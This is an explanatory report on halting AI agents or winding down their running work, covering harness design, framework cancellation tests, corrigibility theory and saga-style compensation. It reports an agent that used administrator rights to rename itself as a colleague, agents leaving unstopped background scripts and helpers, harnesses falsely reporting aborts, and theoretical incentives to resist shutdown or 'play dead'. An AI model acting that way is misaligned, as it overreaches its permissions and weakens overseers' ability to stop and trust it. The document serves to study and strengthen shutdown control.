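# Halting an AI agent in place or winding down what it started

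## What a stop signal ends and what it leaves running

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task over many steps, choosing its own actions and carrying them out with software tools. An authorised person can end its activity with a stop signal, which may be a typed instruction, a button or a switch. The signal may not end everything the agent started. By then, the agent may have scheduled a series of payments, started a second agent or rented a computer, all of which can continue without it. A running project is anything the agent started that can still change, or still needs attention, when the signal arrives.

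After a stop signal, people can treat an agent's running projects in two broad ways. In a freeze, the agent takes no further action and everyone leaves its projects as they are. In a wind-down, someone cancels, completes, reverses or hands over the projects. The agent itself may do this, or a staff member, or a separate program with a short list of permitted actions.

### The parts of an agent

A present-day AI agent is built around a language model, which on its own only writes text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the harness, the program that developers build around the model. The harness sends the model a prompt, carries out the actions requested in its reply, returns the results, and repeats this until the work is done. Its tools let it read files, run commands or open web pages. A permission layer determines which actions may go ahead without a person's approval,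 and a sandbox limits what a command can access. Joshi treats the model's reply as a request rather than a decision, because nothing happens until the harness acts on it.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that a model can, for example, produce the instruction to send an email, but only the program that holds the mail account can send it. People can therefore halt the agent through ordinary measures such as revoking a password or cutting a connection, whatever text the model produces. Perez counts at least six places where a halt can take effect, four of which involve the agent's own software and the machines that run it.

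| Where the stop lands | What ends | What can carry on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Instructions the model has already issued | The model's provider |
| The connection to a tool | Use of that tool | The program, which may retry or find another route | The company using the agent |
| The server that runs the program | That copy of the program | A new copy on another server; the model, for its other users | The company or its cloud operator |
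| The servers that run the model | The model's answers | The program, with tool calls already under way | The model's provider |

Operators can also stop an agent by shutting down its processors or cutting the electricity supply. Even a power cut doesn't undo what the agent has already done to other systems, and it may corrupt the logs that investigators would need.

Stopping the right program can still fail to stop an action already in progress. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. Khan ran very small workflows with no model in them, each with a tool that wrote to a log when its action could no longer be undone, and then cancelled them. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread completed its action after the framework had reported the cancellation. The same happened in the sixth framework,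 written in JavaScript, even with tools of a simpler design. The fault is avoidable, since Python tools that the language could interrupt stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tried them. The tests did not measure how often companies run into the problem.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on three coding agents and finds that a task's identifier can refer to a wrapper around a process rather than the process itself, so the agent may report the task as stopped while the process is still running. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing faults in groups of agents, compares the controls that frameworks offer and finds that most of them depend on cooperation from the software doing the work. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, the recipient of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work".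 Killing a process is one of the few ways to force the work to stop.

### What outlasts the agent

An action in progress usually ends soon after the stop signal, whether or not it succeeds. Other work the agent started can continue for hours or indefinitely, and what happens while it is unattended varies.

A stop signal can leave helper agents running, which are agents that the first agent started to do part of its work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that someone may terminate a supervising agent while its helpers continue unseen, and recommends passing the interruption down to them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, uses the term "zombie agent" for a helper that still acts on borrowed authority after the operator who granted it has shut down. Li and colleagues found at least partial support for both helpers and scheduled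 work in all five of the widely used agents they checked.

Scheduled jobs are simpler than helpers because they make no new decisions, but they can last just as long. The agent hands an instruction to a timer, a background program or another company's system, which then runs without it. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Natalie Shapira and colleagues tried to draw agents into endless loops. One agent, asked to monitor files, wrote two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. When the user asked about doing the same for ten files, the agent correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill later, but it left the two scripts running.

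Stopping an agent can also start new work. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a program that starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. Engineers can use the same mechanism to restrict activity instead. *Always-On Agents* cites a scheme in which a helper's authority expires when its parent's signal stops. Operators therefore need to know what the loss of an agent's signal will trigger before they stop it.

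Resources and locks that an agent still holds after a stop signal may cause growing problems, even though they do nothing new. A rented machine adds to the bill whether or not anyone uses it. A lock keeps other programs from changing data while one program works on it, so if that program stops without releasing the lock, the others may be left waiting. Access permissions may also persist, since a password the agent obtained may still work for anything that has it.

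A half-finished change is often harder to judge from outside. Half of a set of records may have been moved, or a program may have new settings that do not match its old files. Time alone does not make such a change worse, but other software may read the incomplete result and act on it. Lu similarly says that saved instructions, shared memory and altered settings can affect other agents and programs after the original run has ended.

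Completed effects and promises remain after all activity has stopped. Messages have gone out, orders and payments have reached other firms, and records have changed. Perez calls these the blind spot of stopping, since no halt at any of the six places undoes them. Someone may be able to reverse an effect later, for instance with a refund, depending on what it is. A promise is still open after the message that made it has been sent. Another person may be planning around it, so somebody has to keep it or withdraw it.

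One project may belong to several of these kinds. For example, a copy in progress is a half-finished change that usually also holds a lock. The distinctions still matter because a helper or a scheduled job can cause new harm overnight, whereas an error in a completed payment doesn't get worse.

### The shutdown problem

Theorists had noticed the same difficulty before such agents existed. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers correct it or shut it down. They expected such cooperation to be rare, because switching an agent off would hinder almost any goal it might have.

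"Corrigibility" studies this problem with a simple model of an agent that has a shutdown button. The agent takes one action, its programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent takes a final action. It always picks the action with the highest expected score under a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. The aim is to find a utility function that meets five conditions. The agent should shut down if the button is pressed, have no incentive to prevent a press, and have no incentive to cause one. Any helpers or successors it builds should also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

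A natural first attempt uses two scores. Score *N* measures normal work and applies when nobody presses the button; score *S* rewards shutting down and applies when somebody does. If *S* pays too little, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If *S* pays too much, the agent gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose. The authors therefore examined a version with a correction added to *S*:

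correction = (expected *N* if nobody presses) − (expected *S* if somebody presses)

Both branches now have the same expected score whatever the agent does first, so the agent will not give up any amount of *N* just to change the chance of a press.

The correction meets the first condition and spoils the fourth. Suppose the agent is about to write the software for the heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines halt when somebody presses the button costs it 1 point of *N*, in extra work. Leaving that feature out would cost 1,000 points of *S* if a press came, because the machines would carry on. But the correction grows to make up any loss in *S*, so the agent counts only the 1 point it saves and leaves the feature out. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however large the penalty. (The numbers here are only an illustration.)

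Today's agents do not choose their actions by maximising an explicit score of this sort, so the theorem does not predict their behaviour. It is more useful as a warning that designers may make an agent perfectly willing to stop without giving it any reason to build things that also stop.

Whoever writes score *S* has to define what shutting down means, a further difficulty that the paper left open. An agent confined to one computer could save its state to disk and turn off the power. But if an agent halfway through constructing a building drops control of the machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down everything it has begun, some part of it must remain active for hours or days.

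### Shutdown buttons and abort buttons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, distinguished halting an AI from winding down what it started by giving each its own button. In his example, somebody tells an AI to paint a car pink, and the AI builds tiny self-copying machines to do the painting. A working shutdown button makes the AI switch off or suspend itself to disk and take no further action, but the machines it has already made may carry on. An abort button requires the AI to have designed the machines from the outset so that an abort instruction makes all of them, copies included, quietly destroy themselves. The AI then has to do very little when the button is pressed, and the partly completed plan and the abort together should leave the world almost as it was.

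Most of the effort behind an abort button comes before anyone presses it. If an AI built its machines without a way to self-destruct, installing a button later won't give them one.

Arbital's *Shutdown utility function*, an entry on a reference website about AI alignment, makes a similar distinction between two objectives. A shutdown objective should produce an AI that switches itself off and does nothing else. An abort objective would also reward safely cancelling all earlier plans, with the AI suspended and its logs intact. According to the entry, an abort objective would probably be harder to specify.

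In this report's terms, the shutdown button produces a freeze and the abort button produces one form of wind-down. Other forms include finishing the work or handing it to someone else. For the car, finishing might mean letting the machines apply the last of the paint before they destroy themselves.

The options differ in how much action follows the signal, who keeps the authority to take it, and what harm they risk. After a shutdown, the AI does nothing and keeps no authority, and the risk comes from the machines that are still copying themselves. An abort requires a brief burst of activity, and the risk is that the self-destruction fails or does damage. The people who pressed the button are also relying on preparations made by a system they have just decided to stop. Retained authority is the authority an actor still holds after the signal, whether as permissions or as room for judgment.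 It can range from the right to send one abort instruction to the agent's full set of passwords.

### A worked example

Consider an invented company that stops one of its agents at 10 p.m. Its staff arrive at 8 a.m., ten hours later.

The agent had scheduled 400 payments. Of the 150 already sent, 6 were wrong, an error rate of 4 per cent. The bank's scheduler will send the other 250 during the night without further instructions from the agent. At the same error rate, about 10 of those will be wrong, bringing the total to about 16, but the rate can't be used to identify which ones.

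The agent had also locked a table of customer orders to copy it, and the signal arrived halfway through the copy. Two helper agents are still working on parts of the task. The agent rented a cluster of computers that costs $500 an hour, or $5,000 by the time the staff come in. It also promised a supplier an answer, which it has not yet sent.

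## Halting in place

The company's simplest option at 10 p.m. is to stop the agent and leave everything else as it is until the staff can deal with it in the morning. Even this takes several steps, and doing them in the wrong order can lose evidence or set off new activity.

### The steps of a freeze

Once the harness accepts a stop, it first refuses new actions. Under Joshi's rule, it starts no tools and sends no further requests to the model. Checking for a stop signal before every tool call and model request is safer than checking once per round of work, which can let a tool start after the signal arrives. The harness must also withdraw open approval requests, or someone who clicks "Allow" a minute later may start an action that a colleague just tried to prevent. If losing the agent's regular signal would start another task, Lu advises operators to disable that task first.

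The next step is to stop any tools that are already running. A command may start other processes, and the operating system can group these so that one instruction kills them all. Killing them leaves any partly finished work as it is.

The operator then suspends or kills the agent itself. The agent's state has to be saved before a kill, because a kill wipes whatever the agent held only in memory. Logs are less at risk if the harness has been writing them as the agent worked. Joshi recommends recording every action with outside effects before its tool starts, so that if the run ends abruptly, the harness can mark the action "outcome unknown, check before repeating".

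A checkpoint is a saved copy of a running program. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents and controls their permissions, a checkpoint includes the agent's messages, its pending actions and the processes it started, but not the state of outside services. The company's checkpoint would therefore contain the agent's record of what it asked the bank to do, but someone would still have to ask the bank which payments it is about to make.

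Withdrawing the agent's permissions completes the freeze. Operators who doubt that the agent will stop can do this first, because the services that check permissions can refuse its requests without its cooperation. A copy started from an old checkpoint could regain revoked permissions. *Agent libOS* prevents this by checking permissions again whenever someone starts a copy from a checkpoint.

### A reported stop that had not happened

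Joshi tested a stop on Crewroom, a desktop harness Joshi had built. A script stood in for the model and requested a command lasting 30 seconds. Four seconds in, the test sent Ctrl-C, the usual keystroke for interrupting a program. The harness immediately reported that the command was "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and completed its side effect. After about 30 seconds, the harness exited with the code that normally means success. This happened in all three trials. The harness sent no further requests to the model, so it had correctly refused new actions and had failed only to end the running tool.

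Killing the whole harness was cruder than pressing Ctrl-C but worked better. When the test did this four seconds into the command, the command stopped too, in all three trials. When the harness resumed, it passed the model a notice that the outcome was unknown and should be checked. Time limits were no more reliable than Ctrl-C. In a single run, the harness reported that a command had timed out after 3 seconds, but the command finished its work and held everything up for 45 seconds. In 15 of 88 runs, processes that tools had started were still running one second after the harness exited. Joshi did not measure how long they lasted.

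The author tested their own private software in only one of its modes, without a second rater to score the results, so the test doesn't show how common the fault is. But Khan's tests had already found actions taking effect after a reported cancellation in six public frameworks, so the fault is probably not unique to Crewroom. The false report may do more damage than the delay, because an operator who reads that a payment command was aborted might well run it again.

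### Suspending and killing

A suspended agent stays in memory or on disk and takes no steps until someone resumes it. If an operator kills an agent, its process is gone and a restart has to begin from the last saved copy.

The choice between killing and suspending a program can also affect other programs. Killing a program usually breaks its connection to a database, and many databases then undo the unfinished transaction and release its locks. A suspended program may keep both its connection and its locks. Some locks remain either way, for instance if the agent marked a table as "in use" and other programs respect the mark.

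Many frameworks let an agent pause for a person's approval, but this pause may not stop all of the agent's work. Khan tested it in the five frameworks that can pause before an action takes place. In all five, the pause held back one branch of the work while a parallel branch completed its action. An operator who wants to suspend the agent should therefore suspend the entire process.

### Narrow and wide freezes

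A narrow freeze covers only the agent, while a wide one also covers its helper agents, schedules and permissions. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a separate keyboard shortcut that kills every background helper in a session if the user presses it twice within three seconds. Anthropic's *Agent view* describes whole sessions that run in the background with no terminal window attached, so closing the window doesn't stop them.

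A freeze can easily appear to stop more than it does. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that has placed a message in another service's queue and made a reservation there. The operator receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's access token (a digital pass) and sees its process exit. Even then, a remote worker can still pick up the message and act on the reservation. The confirmation shows only that one service accepted the cancellation, and the exit shows only that one process ended. Revoking the token may not be enough either, because the agent may have already used it to create another credential or to start a job that will never check the token again.

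Zhu and Wang also ran a small set of tests that used no real outside services. When the operator only cancelled the task, or only withdrew the authority behind it, an action the agent had already scheduled still went through. The action failed when the operator also blocked the service due to carry it out. The company would therefore need to tell the bank to hold the payments, whatever its staff do to the agent.

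Freezing too widely can stop legitimate work. A helper may be working for two agents, only one of which the company has stopped. Killing the helper ends its work for the other agent, but leaving it alone may let it keep using the stopped agent's authority. Zhu and Wang propose keeping such a helper running only after explicitly switching it to the permission it holds from the other agent. That requires a record of who authorised what, and most companies probably won't have a good one when they need to halt an agent.

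### The case for a freeze

The best reason to halt an agent in place is that it makes no decisions after the stop signal. People often stop an agent because they have begun to doubt its judgment, and any cleanup it did would depend on that same judgment.

Outsiders can also check a freeze fairly easily, by seeing whether the process has ended and whether services refuse its credentials. They don't need to work out what the agent intended. A wind-down is harder to watch, since deleting a temporary file and deleting evidence can look much the same. However, checks on a freeze should not rely on the agent's own account. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies mathematical models in which an agent should end up in a shutdown state that it cannot leave. It proves that, for nearly optimal agents, small changes to the environment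 don't undo this behaviour, with an exception called "playing dead", where the change introduces a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave. A suspended agent that can wake itself would be in such a state.

A freeze also preserves evidence that cleanup tends to overwrite. Files, settings and half-finished changes stay roughly as they were when the signal arrived, so investigators can see what the agent was doing.

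A suspended agent can, in principle, pick up where it left off if the alarm was false, but the evidence is mixed. In one live test in *Resume Means Resume* (2026), an agent told to make one charge did so, and a new copy restored from the saved session did not charge again. In another, a person resumed an agent a second time with a changed decision, but the agent repeated its first answer and the tool ran again with the old value. Khan found that an action taken before a pause ran twice after the agent resumed in the Python and JavaScript versions of one framework, and only once in three others. Software that looks for duplicates may miss the repeat because restored agents word their tool calls differently the second time, according to *ACRFence* (2026). Somebody should compare the payments agent's log with the bank's records before resuming it.

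Shutdown is easier to specify than an abort, which also has to cancel earlier plans safely. On Arbital, Yudkowsky therefore advises working on shutdown first, though he doesn't think it is trivial. An AI whose only aim was to stay off might first build a second machine to make sure nobody ever switched it on again, and that machine might use up everything within reach. Giving every outcome the same score doesn't solve this, because the AI's behaviour would then be undefined.

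Operators of present-day agents can avoid much of this by killing the process from outside. Halting is still easier than winding down, because the same kill command works whatever the agent was doing, whereas cancelling a payment, a database copy and a machine rental takes three different procedures. This is a good reason to build the ability to halt first, but it doesn't determine which option would cost the company less in a particular incident.

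### The case against it

A freeze stops the agent while everything around it continues. Data it had locked stays unavailable to other programs that need it. Services lapse if they depended on the agent for regular work, such as answering customers or renewing a subscription. Under a narrow freeze, scheduled jobs also keep running, with nobody watching for the errors that may have prompted the stop.

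A safe state is a condition in which people can leave a system unattended without it causing harm. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk AI systems in a safe state, but Perez notes that laws rarely specify what counts as one. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven, and none of them fully specified what operators must preserve or when they may restart.

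The company's agent is not in a safe state at 10 p.m. Suppose the locked table costs $3,500 an hour in lost orders, each wrong payment costs $1,000, and the lock stays in place after the agent's process ends. Only a wide freeze suspends the payment schedule.

| Loss by 8 a.m. | Narrow freeze | Wide freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Rented cluster, 10 hours at $500 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Locked orders, 10 hours at $3,500 | $35,000 | $35,000 |
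| About 10 wrong payments at $1,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Total | $50,000 | $40,000 |

The totals exclude the six wrong payments that the bank had already sent, which cost the same in both cases, and any damage the two helpers might do overnight under a narrow freeze. They also exclude late fees. About 240 of the 250 suspended payments were correct, so the wide freeze would lose its advantage if late fees came to more than about $42 for each correct payment.

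Most of the loss comes from the lock, and widening the freeze does not reduce that part. Under the wide freeze, the company loses $4,000 for every hour that nobody deals with the lock and the cluster. If an employee could deal with both at 11 p.m., the same freeze would cost $4,000 in total. A freeze is therefore cheap if somebody competent can step in quickly, but may be very expensive otherwise.

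### Does a good shutdown have to be harmless?

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) presents a formal model that includes the harm of stopping. In the model, a person may request shutdown, and the agent then decides whether to obey. Shutdown is a separate event, written *S* = 0, which requires that the AI and "any subagents" have shut down. The model can therefore describe an agent that agrees to stop but cannot, because it has created helpers that won't stop. By this definition, a narrow freeze that leaves the company's two helpers running is not a shutdown.

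Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if the person requests shutdown, *S* = 0 follows with certainty.
- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the person requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting it continue would be worse for them than shutting it down.
- **Caution:** the expected value of *U* if the agent shuts down is at least zero. *U* measures how well things turn out for the person, and zero is a neutral result.

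The caution requirement is meant to stop an agent from avoiding shutdown requests by making itself indispensable. Such an agent might obey every request it receives, but if stopping it would be disastrous, a vigilant person has no reason to make one. The company's staff would face a mild version of this problem if they knew that pressing the button would cost them $50,000.

With all three conditions in place, the agent leaves the person at or above neutral on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the person asks the agent to stop and it does, so it continues only when that is at least as good as stopping. The overall result is therefore at least as good as if the agent always shut down, which caution ensures is neutral or better on average.

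Whether this answers the objection about locks and lapsed services depends on where the agent's caution comes from. An agent that met the condition would avoid, before the signal, locking a valuable table overnight in a way that only the agent could undo. But the condition does not say how to make an agent cautious. Carey and Everitt show that the balancing correction studied by Soares and colleagues yields a weaker form of shutdown instructability, but only under several assumptions. One of these is that shutting down does no net harm whatever the agent has already done, which is what the objection disputes.

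Carey and Everitt's own algorithm does better because it makes caution a constraint on the agent. But to check the constraint directly, the designer needs to know *U*, the person's true values. Carey and Everitt admit that a designer who knew *U* could build an agent to maximise it, with much less need for a shutdown instruction. They suggest approximating caution by training agents to prefer small or reversible effects. Gunter and colleagues point out that their own model can satisfy the condition by definition if it counts only harmless shutdowns as safe. That is legitimate in a proof, but it doesn't help the company find a harmless shutdown.

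Even an agent that met the condition could leave an expensive mess, because caution concerns the person's overall position, including the good the agent has done. Suppose the agent reliably produces $60,000 of useful work before a stop, and freezing it then costs $50,000. The company is still $10,000 ahead, so the agent passes, although taking ten minutes to release a lock might have saved $35,000. The condition compares shutdown with a neutral baseline, but the company needs to compare ways of shutting down. The condition is also an average, so an agent could meet it through large gains on most nights despite a disaster on one of them.

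Carey and Everitt acknowledge that switching off a system directly can be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, and ineffective if it has passed its work to other agents. They write that the agent would ideally stop influencing the world and "responsibly return control back to the user". For the company, returning control would include freeing the orders table and giving up the cluster, and somebody would have to do both after the signal.

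## How running work is cancelled, completed or reversed

The options for winding down a running project are the same whoever does it: to cancel it, let it finish, roll it back, compensate for it, hand it to someone else, or leave it alone and tell the people affected. The right choice depends largely on how far the project has got, so a wind-down usually begins with finding that out.

### What each operation requires

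A rollback restores a system to a saved earlier state. A compensating action offsets a completed action that cannot be erased, as a refund offsets a payment.

| Operation | What somebody has to know | What permission it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | Whether the action has happened yet, and how to identify it | To withdraw scheduled or queued work |
| Let finish | Which steps remain, and whether they are correct | The project keeps the permissions it already uses |
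| Roll back | What the saved state contains, and what others have changed since | To overwrite the current state |
| Compensate | Exactly what the agent did, and which rules apply to undoing it | To take the offsetting action, such as issuing a refund |
| Hand over | What is complete, and what the agent still owed to whom | To transfer the work, plus access for the new owner |
| Leave alone and disclose | Who may be relying on the result | To contact them |

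Correcting one mistake may take several of these operations. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent used its administrator rights to rename its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited for a reply until the run ended. Rolling back the agent's own state would not restore the account name, which is stored in the company's chat system. Somebody would have to change the name back and tell the colleague to ignore the message.

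Permission to do something doesn't always include permission to undo it. A company may let an agent book flights but not cancel them. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that authority should only shrink as one actor passes it to another. Under that rule, an agent that cannot cancel a booking cannot give a helper that power. A freeze withdraws the agent's permissions, which would also remove any authority it had passed on. Whoever performs the wind-down therefore needs permissions from another source.

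A project that is left to finish can still fail if a freeze has withdrawn permissions it needs. An operator who wants a database copy to complete should check which password it uses before revoking any.

### The saga model

The standard model for reversing a long piece of work comes from database research. A long transaction can hold parts of a database and delay many shorter ones, much as the company's agent does with the orders table. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and letting other transactions run in between. The database system guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions make up for the part that ran.

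Call the steps *T*1, *T*2 and so on, and the actions that compensate for them *C*1, *C*2 and so on. If the stop signal arrives after *k* steps, the full sequence is:

*T*1, *T*2, …, *Tk*, then *Ck*, …, *C*2, *C*1

A single command can kill an agent however many steps it has completed, but reversing its work takes a compensating action for each step, so an agent that has completed 300 steps leaves 300 actions to run. In *Static vs Dynamic SAGAs* (2010), a formal study of the saga model, these actions run in reverse order for steps that ran one after another, and in parallel for steps that ran in parallel.

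The more of a project an agent has completed, the longer it takes to reverse and the less time it takes to finish. Suppose an agent is copying customer records to a new system in ten batches, each taking six minutes to copy and two minutes to delete. After five batches, finishing would take 30 minutes and reversing would take 10. After eight batches, finishing would take 12 minutes and reversing would take 16. On time alone, the company should reverse the copy if the stop signal comes before the eighth batch is complete, and finish it otherwise. However, finishing means carrying out more of a plan that somebody has just stopped, so it makes sense only if the reason for the stop casts no doubt on the remaining steps.

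Some projects also have a point after which they cannot be reversed. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern*, a guide for software developers, calls the step at this point a pivot. Steps before the pivot need compensating actions, while steps after it have to be safe to retry, because the system can then reach a consistent state only by completing them. If the agent in the example deletes the old records once it has copied them all, the deletion is the pivot. Until then, the company can delete the copies and keep using the old system, but afterwards somebody has to finish connecting its other programs to the new one.

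Microsoft's guide *Compensating Transaction pattern* advises developers to put irreversible steps after all the critical checks have succeeded. This is harder with an agent that chooses its steps as it goes, because the agent may reach an irreversible step before anyone has identified it as one.

Splitting a transaction into a saga also has a drawback. Other programs can run between the steps and use results that a later compensating action will remove. *A Reversible Perspective on Petri Nets and Event Structures* (2023) notes that a saga is therefore not all-or-nothing in the usual sense. For example, if a delivery program read a newly copied record and dispatched a parcel, deleting the copy would not bring the parcel back.

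### The order of reversal

Undoing steps in reverse order is a safe default because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If an agent opened a storage account and then put files in it, closing the account before dealing with the files could make them unreachable.

Independent steps don't need this order. Microsoft suggests starting with the data that inconsistency would harm most, and doing some steps at the same time. The company's payments and its rented cluster are unconnected, so its staff can deal first with whichever is doing more damage. But a helper that is still running might write to the orders table or lock it again, so the staff should stop both helpers before unlocking the table.

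In ordinary software, a developer can work out these dependencies in advance, because the program follows known paths. With an agent, the developer would have to anticipate every sequence of actions it might choose. The alternative is to record what the agent does and work out the order afterwards.

### Robust Agent Compensation

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built on this principle. RAC intercepts an agent's tool calls. Before each call, it writes the tool's name and inputs to a permanent log and marks the call as pending. Afterwards, it adds the result and marks the call as completed or failed.

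When a call fails, RAC first retries it if the error looks temporary. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model to suggest a different tool. If that fails too, RAC reverses everything the agent has done:

1. It reads the completed calls from the log and works out which ones depended on which.
2. It sorts them so that each call comes before the calls it depended on.
3. For each call, it finds a tool with the opposite effect, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight".
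4. It takes the inputs for that tool from the original call, such as the booking reference.
5. It runs the tool and marks the original call as compensated.

Perera and colleagues call this a rollback, although it uses compensating actions rather than restoring a saved state. Developers can list the pairs of opposite tools in the agent's settings or in the tool descriptions. If they don't, RAC uses a language model to find them.

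A failed tool call, not a stop signal, triggers this procedure. Operators could use the same steps after a stop, as long as RAC kept its own permissions. They would also need to change the last step, in which RAC gives the agent a summary of the reversal and lets it continue.

Perera and colleagues compared four set-ups: an ordinary agent, the same agent with written instructions to recover from failures, an agent with RAC, and SagaLLM, in which a language model plans the whole task and its reversals in advance. They ran each problem three times, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On existing tests, where the instructions mention the failures that may occur, RAC and SagaLLM succeeded about equally often. In the airline customer-service tasks, both succeeded in 97 per cent of runs, compared with 82 per cent for the ordinary agent. RAC was often much faster than SagaLLM, taking 15 seconds on one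 planning task that took SagaLLM 646 seconds.

The more relevant results come from three tasks that Perera and colleagues added, with failures that the instructions did not mention.

| Task | Ordinary agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs when machines break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Schedule jobs when machines break down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
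| Book three flights when the third always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight task is the closest to a wind-down, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings to leave nothing behind. RAC did best at it, but with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all four set-ups failed the task in all three runs. Perera and colleagues attribute such declines to the model hallucinating, or making things up.

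Each score comes from only three runs, too few to rank the systems with much confidence. The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain, because its published code did not work and Perera and colleagues had to repair it. In the flight task, RAC relied on a language model to match tools with their opposites, and the paper gives no result for that task with pairs written by hand. We therefore can't tell whether the failures occurred because the log-based procedure works poorly or because the model matched the wrong tools.

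Automatic reversal can also take far more actions than necessary. In an extra run of the task with permanent breakdowns, Perera and colleagues removed SagaLLM's usual limits. The system got stuck in a loop of making new plans and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it stopped. An automated wind-down should probably have a cap on the number of actions it can take.

If RAC cannot find an opposite for a tool, it treats the tool as having had no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because many harmless operations, such as printing text on a screen, have no opposite, and an error each time would disrupt normal work. But the rule would also apply to sending an email, which does have side effects. The published procedure reverses the agent's actions from last to first, and if a compensating action fails, it stops and sends the user an error report. The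 agent's earlier actions would then remain in place.

### How little of this exists

Few researchers have built ways to reverse an agent's work. *Always-On Agents* classified 435 works, mostly on agents and their memory, and found that only 27 offered any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's stored information was corrupted, or what resources recovery required.

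Even the figure of 27 is generous, because it combines three abilities: restoring an agent's stored information, undoing a partly completed task, and reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. *Always-On Agents* describes the last of these as the rarest. The survey is not a complete count of the field, but many of its searches targeted work on rollback and related controls, so it is unlikely to have missed much of that work by not looking for it.

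Restoring the agent's own state is the most familiar of the three, but it may not achieve much by itself. Wang and colleagues used a language model to assess 95 failed runs, and it judged that restoring the state would have been enough in 35. In 56 others, it attributed the failure to the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would probably have repeated the mistake. Nobody has yet checked a sample of these judgments by hand. The runs were also unusually easy to reverse, since in 92 of them the agent changed nothing in any shared or outside system.

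### The limits of reversal

Once someone has read a message, the company can send a correction but can't unsend the original, which the reader may already have acted on. If a supplier has bought materials to fill an order, cancelling the order leaves the supplier with the materials. Compensation may also be partial by design, as in Microsoft's example of a cancelled flight that doesn't qualify for a full refund.

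Rollback can harm people who had nothing to do with the agent. If customers have placed orders since the last saved copy of a database, restoring that copy deletes their orders. Compensating actions avoid this by changing only what the agent changed, but someone has to know exactly which changes the agent made.

A compensating action can also fail. *Static vs Dynamic SAGAs* treats this as a catastrophe that ends the whole process, which is reasonable in a formal model but little help to an operator. Microsoft recommends recording progress so that the wind-down can resume from the step that failed, and alerting a person when retries don't work. It also advises making each step safe to repeat. Some steps, such as releasing a lock, are usually harmless to repeat already, but sending a $1,000 refund twice loses $1,000 unless the bank recognises the second request as a duplicate.

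An action with an unknown outcome needs checking before anyone reverses or repeats it. Suppose the stop signal interrupts an agent just after it has asked a bank to charge a customer $1,000. If somebody sends a refund and the charge never went through, the company gives away $1,000. The bank's records should show whether the customer was charged, but Microsoft points out that a step may be blocked rather than failed, so a charge missing from the records now may still appear later. The operator should cancel the request or wait until the bank confirms that it has expired.

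Reversing everything can also remove the benefits of an agent's work. RAC's procedure would try to recall all 150 payments the company's agent has sent, although 144 were correct. In an extreme example from Arbital's *Low impact*, people ask an AI to cure cancer while changing as little else as possible, and it causes enough other deaths to keep the death rate constant. Microsoft gives a milder example of a traveller who has three flights booked but cannot get a room at the chosen hotel. Offering another hotel is better than cancelling the flights automatically, and the traveller should decide.

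### The company's thirteen actions

The company can wind down its agent's projects with 13 actions, in roughly this order:

| Action | Operation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the batch of 250 unsent payments | Cancel | 1 |
| Stop the two helpers | Cancel | 2 |
| Roll back the half-finished copy, then unlock the orders table | Roll back | 2 |
| Release the rented cluster | Cancel | 1 |
| Ask for the return of the six wrong payments | Compensate | 6 |
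| Tell the supplier who will answer, and when | Hand over | 1 |
| Total | | 13 |

The staff cancel the payments first because the bank could send more of them at any moment. Cancelling the batch also stops the correct payments in it, which the staff will have to schedule again once they have found the wrong ones. Next, they stop the helpers, for the reason given earlier, and then deal with the table. The original is intact, so they only need to delete the new version. After that, they save any logs on the cluster and release it. They wait until then because the cluster may hold part of the copy, and at $500 an hour, a delay of a few minutes costs little.

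A later signal would have made the list longer. If the bank had already sent all 400 payments, there would be no batch to cancel, but about 16 wrong payments to recover instead of 6, for a total of about 22 actions. The list would still be much shorter than that of a strict saga, which would reverse every payment.

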